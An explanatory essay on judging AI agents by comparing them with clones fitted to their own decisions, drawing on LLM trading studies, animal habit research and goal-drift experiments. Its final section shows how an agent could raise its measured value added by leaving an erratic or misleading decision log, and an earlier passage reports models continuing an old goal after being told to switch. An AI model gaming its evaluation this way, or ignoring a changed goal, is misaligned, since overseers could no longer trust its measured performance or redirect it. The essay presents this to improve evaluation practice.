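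$$\text{return gap} = R_{\text{fund}} - (R_{\text{frozen}} - \text{expenses})$$

Suppose a fund earned 2.0% from July to September after expenses of 0.3%. The stocks it held on June 30 would have returned 2.1% without any trading, or 1.8% after the same expenses. The return gap is the difference between 2.0% and 1.8%, or 0.2 percentage points.

The frozen portfolio results from a very simple policy of doing nothing. The return gap therefore measures value added, unlike the predictability score, although over a weak baseline. It reflects the size and timing of every trade, as well as trading costs. It counts routine and unusual trades the same way, so it can't separate habit from fresh judgment.

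The return gap's frozen holdings also change with every report. If a manager buys an excellent stock on June 29, the stock is already part of the June 30 holdings, so its later gains do not count toward the gap. An evaluator with a complete log of an agent's trades can avoid this by freezing the portfolio at several dates and following each version for longer.

Reuter suggests sorting funds by both predictability and return gap. If unpredictable managers outperform only when their return gap is also high, their trading is probably the reason. If they outperform just as much with a return gap near zero, the reason is more likely the kind of stocks they hold. Cohen and colleagues cite the study by Kacperczyk and colleagues but do not report this comparison.

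### Where AI traders' returns come from

Rankings of AI traders usually go by total return, which depends heavily on whether the market rose. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, instead split the returns into parts. Six language models from four companies traded 56 large US stocks in 91 simulated runs. The runs covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. After every fifth trading day, the model received prices, indicators, its current holdings and recent headlines, and placed orders that the simulation filled at the next day's opening price. Wang fitted this equation to each run's daily returns:

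$$R_t - R_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{market}_t + \beta_2\,\text{size}_t + \beta_3\,\text{growth}_t + \beta_4\,\text{momentum}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

*R*<sub>f</sub> is the return on short-term government debt. The four β terms are what the run earned from its exposures, either by holding stocks in general or by leaning toward small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha (α) is the remaining return, which could come from picking good stocks.

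None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence by itself, because a single run would have needed an alpha of around 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models' stock picking probably added nothing and may have lost money. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of the return when the absolute values of its parts are added up.

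Wang also used a linear regression to predict whether a model would buy each stock it did not already own, based on the information in the model's prompt. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with a high news score, which measured how positive the recent headlines were. An increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of a purchase by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 3.0%. But the news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with the stock's return relative to the market over the next five days. The other features in the prompt did not reliably predict returns either.

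The models' explanations still cited the news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. Wang then tested two of the models without headlines and with headlines about the wrong company. Without headlines, they earned 0.3 percentage points less per run on average, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7. With the wrong headlines, they earned 2.2 points less, and that interval also included zero. The quality of their individual decisions did not measurably change in either test.

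In a third test, which resembles a placebo policy, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. The models' runs averaged the 54th percentile of these random versions, while a model without skill would average the 50th. Because the day, direction and sector stayed the same, the test measures only the choice of stock within a sector.

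A simple rule that followed market trends earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any model averaged in either period. In 2022 it lost 5.9%, while five of the six models lost less or made a small profit. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of trading in stock options, language models beat a mechanical rule by 17.5 percentage points on one task and roughly matched it on the other. However, they earned less than they would have by holding the stocks.

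Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, found much the same among large Chinese stocks. Ten language models traded from January 2024 to April 2026 without seeing company names or dates. Five earned more than the market index. But after subtracting what they earned from the market and from general investing styles, nine of the ten had lost between 0.7% and 77.8% on their choice of stocks. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2%.

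### Predictable and badly timed

An AI trader can be quite predictable and do worse than chance. In *RetailAgent*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed language models the price of an unnamed stock during the day and had them repeatedly choose to hold it or stay out. The researchers compared the stock's returns when the model held it with its returns when the model stayed out, after removing the effect of how often the model chose to hold.

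In an invented example, a model holds a stock for six of ten intervals in a day. The stock gains an average of 0.01% per interval when the model holds it and 0.03% when it doesn't. The model makes a profit, but holding the stock for six random intervals would have made more on average. Zhang and colleagues found persistently bad timing of this kind across different models and time scales. Most of the effect went away when they shuffled the order of a model's choices, so the problem was when the models held the stock, not how often.

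A good clone would copy this bad timing. The model's value added over the clone would be close to zero, so an owner might conclude that the clone is an acceptable replacement. Both would do worse than a placebo policy that held the stock just as often but at random times. An evaluator who tests only against a clone can therefore miss that the habit is harmful. When Zhang and colleagues let the models read their earlier notes, the models stuck to their choices longer. Their timing also got worse, both on days when they held the stock and on days when they stayed out.

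### Trading agents in production

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two large groups of agents that their research group operated. In the first, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrencies with users' money for 21 days. In the second, about 500 to 600 agents traded mostly simulated money at live prices for about ten weeks. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices.

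Some of the agents' decisions would be very easy to clone. In the second group, agents could trade with borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses. The median agent traded at five times its own stake in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, even though prices moved almost six times as much in the latter. The amount agents borrowed did vary with a risk setting that the user chose in advance. The agents also strongly favored the nine assets displayed in a list of market movers, which made up 46.5% of their trades, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random from the available assets.

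A fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have earned 0.39 percentage points more per position (interval 0.21 to 0.57) than the agents' own decisions about when to close the same positions. About 60% of this improvement came from avoiding a small number of total losses. None of the 16 rules that Barton and colleagues tried would have been profitable, so the rule mainly limited the damage from bad purchases.

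Other decisions were almost impossible to predict. Barton and colleagues showed three models each of 280 recorded situations three times and required them to choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in about 90 to 95%. The varying choices did no better or worse than the stable ones, and both were close to chance. Even the best possible clone would therefore often have disagreed with the Qwen models, but there was no sign that the disagreements reflected judgment.

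### Which studies fitted a clone

*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) instead varied how much three language models reasoned before ranking 100 US stocks on each of 241 days in 2024, while keeping their information the same. In nine comparisons over the full year, a little more reasoning never produced a reliable gain after trading costs, though most of the results were too uncertain to rule one out. In a repeated test on 48 days with company names removed, a low level of reasoning reduced a DeepSeek model's returns by about 0.09 percentage points a day compared with no reasoning.

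These studies all ask whether a trader's decisions are worth something, but few of them fitted a policy to the trader's own choices:

| Study | Policy fitted to the trader's own choices | What it compared returns with |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Neural network | Other managers, and other positions in the same fund |
| Wang | Linear regression on the prompt | Market exposure, random stocks, fixed rules |
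| Zhang and colleagues | None | The same choices in random order |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | Market and style exposure |
| Barton and colleagues | None for trading | Fixed rules for closing positions |
| Chen and Wang | None | The same model with less reasoning |

Only the first two studies fitted something like a clone, and neither let it trade. Wang's regressions could have picked stocks on new days, and subtracting their returns from the models' returns would have given the models' value added. The models' picks were close to random, so the difference would probably have been small. Hasanhodzic and Lo's hedge fund clones had returns to compare, but the clones imitated the funds' returns, not the managers' decisions.

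*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) shows that cloning an AI trader is at least practical. A small network was trained on an LLM agent's decisions in a simulated market. The original 102-day simulation took 203,100 model calls and about 93 minutes. Another run, with the clone making the decisions, took about two minutes and no model calls. The purpose was to reduce the time and model calls such simulations need, not to test whether the LLM traded better than its clone.

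### Why the results for managers do not carry over

We can't safely conclude from the fund study that an AI trader's most surprising trades are its best ones, partly because fund managers and AI traders have different kinds of information. A fund manager can visit a company, talk to its executives or have years of experience with its industry, and none of this is in the network's inputs. The manager's unexpected trades may therefore reflect valuable private information. An AI trader's prompt usually contains all its information about the current situation, and the trader's owner can give the clone all of it. The trader would then have to combine the information better than the clone does, and Wang found nothing in the prompt that reliably predicted returns.

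A language model has one hidden source of information, its memory of past markets. Given no market data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their actual moves. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25 and could have been due to chance. Wang found no sign that this memory improved the model's trading, but the memory could still make some surprising trades look good in a test on old data.

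Randomness is also a much larger part of an AI trader's unpredictability than of a fund manager's. Cohen and colleagues could not measure how much of the managers' unpredictability was noise, because a manager can't face the same quarter twice. With a language model, the owner can increase the noise by changing a sampling setting, which would make the trader harder to clone without giving it any new insight.

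Unlike AI traders, the managers had also been selected for past performance. Their jobs depended on it, and the study included only funds with at least seven years of data, so managers whose unusual decisions went badly may have lost their funds before they could enter the sample. Wang's models started trading with a general prompt and no record of success. The result also compares different managers, so it does not show that any one of them would have earned more by becoming less predictable.

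An evaluator could test this directly for an AI trader by fitting a clone to its early trades, then sorting its later trades by the probability the clone assigned to each. The evaluator would measure how much each trade gained compared with the clone's choice on the same day, counting a price rise after a sale as a loss. Rerunning the trader several times in the situations that led to unexpected trades would show which of those trades it would make again. If the repeated trades did no better than the clone's choices, the trader's unexpected decisions would have no measurable value, even if it had explained them carefully.

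## What the comparison says about judgment and habit

When a clone predicts what an agent will do next, it is tempting to conclude that the agent acts from habit. The argument has three steps:

1. A simple policy fitted to the agent's past predicts this decision.
2. A decision that such a policy can produce needs no judgment now.
3. So the agent used no judgment.

### Where the argument fails

Suppose a doctor thinks through every sore throat from scratch and always reaches the standard answer, which is antibiotics if a test finds bacteria and rest if it doesn't. A one-line rule predicts every prescription without any thinking, so both premises are true, yet the doctor still used judgment. The rule shows only that these answers can be reached without it. The doctor's thinking might also matter later. If the antibiotic turned out to be contaminated, the doctor would stop prescribing it, but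 the rule would still call for it.

The word "now" in the second premise is also a problem. Suppose a refund agent worked out in January that many requests from one delivery depot were fraudulent, and has referred them to staff ever since. A clone fitted in March refers them too. Referring them in April takes no new judgment, but the clone gets them right only because the agent used judgment in January. If the two perform equally well in April, the shop can't conclude that the agent's judgment was worthless, or that the clone would detect the next fraud.

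A simple policy fitted to an agent's past behavior usually matches most of the agent's decisions but not all of them, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter. Suppose a pharmacist checks prescriptions at $5 each and rejects the one in a thousand that would seriously harm the patient. A policy that approves everything agrees with the pharmacist 99.9% of the time. If preventing the harm is worth $50,000, the pharmacist's checks are still worth ten times what they cost. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen prescriptions has a 37% chance of including no dangerous one, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3,000. An evaluator who suspects that such cases exist should collect them deliberately, then weight them by how often they really occur.

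Being unpredictable doesn't show that an agent is using judgment either. An agent that approves or refers each request by tossing a coin uses no judgment, yet no clone can be expected to match it more than half the time. An agent's departures from its clone are evidence of judgment only if they are associated with better outcomes. *C* measures this association in the lens model, and it is the reason the returns of unpredictable fund managers were worth checking.

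The comparison can still show whether the agent was worth paying for, because that depends on results and prices. Whether the agent used judgment is a separate question about how it reached its decisions. If the agent and the clone get equally good results on a large and representative set of new cases, then the agent's deliberation was not worth its extra cost on cases like those, even if the agent reasoned carefully every time, as the doctor did. Conversely, an agent that follows a routine without any judgment may be worth paying for if its clone keeps breaking down in long tasks.

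### How psychologists test for habit

Psychologists define a habit as behavior that persists even when the person no longer wants its outcome or the behavior no longer produces it. This definition does not depend on how predictable the behavior is. Someone who flips a light switch during a power cut, for example, is acting from habit. Goal-directed behavior changes under those conditions.

The standard test is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then made one group averse to the lever food and a control group averse to the free food. They did this by pairing the food with an injection that made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous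 Instrumental Chain*). Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food.

The rats that had become averse to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. The lever produced nothing during the test, so they couldn't have learned then that pressing it led to something unpleasant. They must have already known which food the lever produced and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. These rats were therefore acting toward a goal, not from habit.

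According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found that extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever out of habit after its reward was devalued, and many later studies repeated the result. Dickinson argued that this habit forms because overtrained animals press so steadily that they no longer experience how changes in their pressing affect the reward, rather than because of the amount of training itself.

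This makes it hard to detect habit with a clone. A rat pressing for food and a rat pressing from habit behave differently only after something changes, such as the food's value. Before the devaluation, their logs could be identical, and a clone would fit both equally well.

Persistence can also be mistaken for habit. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After a single pairing of the sugar water with illness, the rats did less of the second action but about as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again before the test did less of the first action too. The earlier persistence was therefore not simply habit, because the rats had to taste the drink again to learn that it had become unpleasant.

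People can also appear to act from habit when they are not. Several experiments had reported that many participants kept working for a food after eating their fill of it, apparently from habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) used money instead of food and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most of the 107 students changed their behavior in response, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who persisted were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Persistence is evidence of habit only if the person, animal or agent has registered the change.

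### Habits as copies of past behavior

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, propose a habit system that is very close to a clone. In their theory, habits are "value-free", meaning that the system repeats whatever action has been most frequent in a situation, regardless of the results. It counts every past action, including those that a separate goal-directed system chose, so deliberate choices can gradually turn into habits.

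A simple rule with this property keeps a strength *H* for each action *k* in a given situation and updates it after each choice *a*:

$$H_k \leftarrow H_k + \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=k] - H_k\big)$$

The bracket **1**[*a* = *k*] is 1 if the choice was action *k* and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of change. The formula contains no reward. If η is 0.01, an action's strength that starts close to 1 halves after 69 consecutive choices of other actions. A rolling clone that gives recent decisions more weight would work in the same way.

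Miller and colleagues simulated a learner with a goal-directed system and a habit system. For 1,000 rounds, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, and then the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed system soon favored B, but the habit system kept favoring A until the learner had chosen B consistently for a long time.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found that people formed stronger habits for choices they made more often during training. But the study's six laboratory measures of habit did not agree with each other, so a single test is unlikely to settle whether an AI agent has habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) warn against treating behavior as either completely goal-directed or completely habitual.

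Unlike the habit system in this theory, a clone is outside the agent and has no influence on it. If the clone matches the agent while conditions are stable, the agent may have a habit system of its own, or it may be pursuing a goal that repeatedly requires the same action.

### Changing the goal of an AI agent

The same logic can be used to test AI agents. The evaluator changes the goal, the payoffs or a decisive fact, then checks whether the agent adjusts its decisions correctly where its clone does not. For a refund agent, the goal might change to keeping customers happy even at a loss, a wrong approval might become ten times as expensive, or a manufacturer might recall a kettle.

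Take the recall. The agent has always referred kettle refunds without a receipt to staff, and a new notice tells it to approve all kettle refunds. The evaluator picks 100 kettle requests where the right decision is now different and 100 requests for other products where it is the same as before. The agent decides each request once with the notice and once without it. Four agents might do as follows (the numbers are invented):

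| Agent | Decisions changed, kettles | Decisions changed, other products |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 95 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Habitual | 6 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Overreacting | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Erratic | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The other products are necessary because an agent that approved everything after reading the notice would get a perfect score on kettles. They also reveal random variation in the agent's decisions. If the agent changes 4% of its decisions between two runs without the notice, then 4 changes in 100 with the notice are not evidence that it had an effect.

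A clone whose inputs leave out the notice won't change any decisions, so it is easy to beat here, but it shows what the old routine would have done. If the clone's inputs include the changed fact, its decision may change too. For example, a clone fitted to an agent that referred every refund above $200 will also refer a request that someone edits from $150 to $250. The agent is right to refer the edited request, but it is still following its routine.

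The agent should get no feedback on its decisions during the test, just as the rats got no food. Otherwise it could learn the new rule by trial and error. To check whether the agent registered the change, the evaluator can ask a copy of it after the test what the notice requires. To check whether the agent is able to act on the change, the evaluator can give the notice to a fresh copy with no history. If the fresh copy handles the kettles correctly and the long-running agent doesn't, the agent's history is the likely cause.

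Ability needs a separate check because a weak agent can fail for reasons other than habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about an agent that finds its way through grids. The agent coped well with changes to the grid that left the task equally difficult, but it responded to irrelevant objects that looked like goals, which is a reason to include a misleading change in the test too.

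Passing shows that an agent's choices depend on its goal. The agent may still be following a rule simple enough for a new clone to learn from its decisions after the recall, so passing does not show that the agent will be worth its price next month.

### Language models after a change

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. Language models managed a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with the goal of maximizing profit. The researchers then edited the original instructions to make the goal minimizing emissions, and let the same model continue for 10 steps. Messages in the simulation pressured the model to act against whichever goal was active.

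Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit after the goal changed. Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. These models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about which of today's models would switch. But it shows that one model, run with and without extended reasoning, can look the same while the goal is stable and behave very differently once it changes.

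The failures are not clear evidence of habit, however. Menon and colleagues edited the old instructions without announcing the change, and could not tell whether the models that persisted had missed it or had decided to stay consistent with their earlier actions.

In another experiment, the models took over from a weaker model that had bought low-emission stocks and kept them after the goal changed to profit. Most recognized the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the old holdings they should have sold. An evaluator who looked only at new purchases would have missed the failure to sell.

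Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had found a similar pattern in older models, which erred more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying new ones. The longer a model had pursued a temporary goal, the worse it was at returning to its main goal, much as overtraining affected the rats. GPT-4o mini did badly after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost unaffected after 64.

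To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the history with meaningless filler of the same length, which had much less effect. Replacing only the model's own earlier responses with random text had a stronger effect, which grew with the number of responses replaced. This suggests the models were imitating their own past messages, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

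These experiments changed the goal, whereas *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) changed which actions worked. Agents scheduled meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and tools in the other groups returned a failure message. The group that worked changed without warning during a 90-turn session. For comparison, Ye also continued each session from the same point without the change.

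| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, change to a new group | Periods with one fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 9% |

A model had a fixed routine in a period if it called the same set of tool groups on every turn when it called any. GPT-5.5 rarely had one, and it usually completed its task after a change, but it completed the task by trying several groups at once. After a change to a new group, only 25% of its calls went to the tools that worked.

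Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The score was the share of calls that went to the working group in each period after a change, multiplied across those periods. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models hardly improved.

The instruction is a very simple policy. A clone whose inputs included the result of the last call would easily learn this policy and adapt to the next change as quickly as GPT-5.5 did. Flexible behavior can therefore be routine too, and an evaluator who wants to find more than routine has to change something outside the clone's inputs.

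The result also depends on the kind of change, since a test that reverses an old rule is likely to be harder than one that introduces a new rule. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to work out the hidden rules of an environment that later changed. In 17.7% of episodes, they noticed that new factors had replaced old ones but missed that a familiar factor now had the opposite effect. In only 4.1% did they notice the reversal but miss the replacement.

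### Persisting when nothing has changed

Some research on language models describes behavior that looks like habit, but the experiments don't include a change that could confirm it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 repeatedly choose between two planets in search of gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each version of the task.

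In one version, both planets had a 25% chance of gold. With the least random settings, in 90 to 97% of games the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time. After a round without gold, they switched only 3 to 9% of the time. They almost always started with Planet X, and the planet they stayed with often depended on early luck.

This persistence did not reduce the models' average reward, because every way of choosing between two equal planets earns an average of 25 rewards. Even a policy that maximized only gold would have no reason to switch between planets known to be equal. Without that information, checking the other planet more often would have been sensible. Wang, Ward and Zhang reasonably criticize the models for exploring too little, but that is a different fault from pursuing an outcome that has lost its value.

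In the other version, Planet X had a 75% chance of gold and Planet Y 25%. With suitable settings, the models earned about 73 to 74 rewards, close to the 75 that a player who always chose X would average. The models also tended to try X first, so a fixed preference for X would have looked like successful learning.

The better planet never changed in either version, and the models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason in writing. The experiment therefore shows that these models settle on one planet early and rarely try the other. To test for habit, researchers could tell a model halfway through that gold from the planet it chooses most is now worthless, and see whether it switches.

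*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports a similar tendency in unfamiliar games, where LLM agents reused previously successful strategies more often than people did. Reusing a successful strategy is often the right choice, so this is not evidence of habit either.

### Knowing better and choosing worse

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models. In one task, a model had to cross a five-by-five grid but was shown only the squares next to its position. They trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity how far from the goal each possible move would leave it. They then compared the probe's top-ranked move with the model's preferred move.

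The probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58% of the situations tested, and the opposite happened in fewer than 2%. In a simulated online shop, where the choice was which product to click on, only the probe was right in 40 to 44% of situations and only the model was right in 8 to 13%.

A clone would copy the agent's bad moves, so the comparison might show no value added even if the agent had useful information about the alternatives. Value added measures only what affects the agent's actions. An agent can therefore do no better than its clone either because it has nothing more to contribute or because it doesn't use the information it has.

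The models' choices resembled habit because they did not follow the value of the outcomes. One model went back and forth between the same moves in 81% of its grid runs. But nobody changed the goal or reduced the value of an outcome, so the study does not show that earlier repetition caused the bad moves. The models may just have been poor at turning information into action.

It is also uncertain how much the models had computed themselves. Luo and colleagues trained the probe on correct distances, so it may have combined pieces of information that the models never combined. They partly addressed this by changing the models' internal activity in the direction associated with better moves. Success on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model and by 6 and 9 percentage points for the others. This is good evidence that the activity they changed can influence choices, but weaker evidence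 that the models had already computed the best move, because the probe determined which move to encourage. The system also replaced some impossible moves with the probe's best legal one, which may account for part of the gain.

### If value added becomes a target

An agent's value added over its own clone is a poor target for training agents or choosing between them. It is the agent's average result minus the clone's, *J*(*A*) − *J*(*C*), so the agent can raise it by getting better results or by leaving a log that produces a worse clone. Suppose an agent knows the right decision for 90% of requests, approval and referral are right equally often, and a clone can learn the agent's rule perfectly from a consistent log. The clone always makes the agent's most frequent choice for each kind of request.

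| Behavior in the log | Behavior in the test | Agent right | Clone right | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its rule | Follows its rule | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | Follows its rule | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Does the opposite of its rule | Follows its rule | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Reverses a fifth of its choices | Reverses a fifth of its choices | 74% | 90% | −16 points |

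The agent performs equally well on the test in the first three rows, but its measured value added is 40 points higher when its past behavior was erratic and 80 points higher when its past record was very poor. Being equally erratic in the log and the test lowers its measured value added, because the clone leaves out the random reversals.

In longer tasks, erratic behavior can widen an agent's lead over its clone, even during the test. For example, a support agent may get equally good results whether it asks for the account number before or after restarting the phone. If it varies the order at random, a crude clone may mix up the two procedures and ask for the number twice or not at all. The clone then does worse, while the agent does as well as before.

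A company can cause this just by choosing the agent with the highest value added, even if no agent plans it. Suppose one agent gets 870 of 1,000 requests right and its clone gets 850, while another agent gets 820 right and its clone gets 780. The second agent has twice the value added, but the company would get 50 fewer correct decisions by choosing it.

Rewarding unpredictability directly would be even worse. In the game with one good planet and one bad one, Wang, Ward and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5's temperature, which makes its output more random. The model then chose the good planet 65% of the time instead of 98%, and its average reward fell from 74 to 50.

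The simplest remedy is to choose and train agents on their results minus their running costs, and to keep the comparison with the clone for deciding whether an agent is still worth paying for. If a company wants to subtract a baseline anyway, it should use the same one for every candidate. With a common baseline *B*, the difference between two agents' scores is

$$[J(A_1)-J(B)] - [J(A_2)-J(B)] = J(A_1)-J(A_2)$$

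so neither agent can gain from a poor record. The baseline could be a clone of last year's agent or a program that someone has tuned for good results.

An evaluator who compares an agent with its own clone should always report both results, not just the gap. In the table above, a clone that is right only 10% of the time would be an obvious warning. Rerunning the agent on old situations, as one would after a version change, also helps. If its decisions differ greatly from the logged ones even though its model and instructions are unchanged, the log is not a fair record of what the agent can do.
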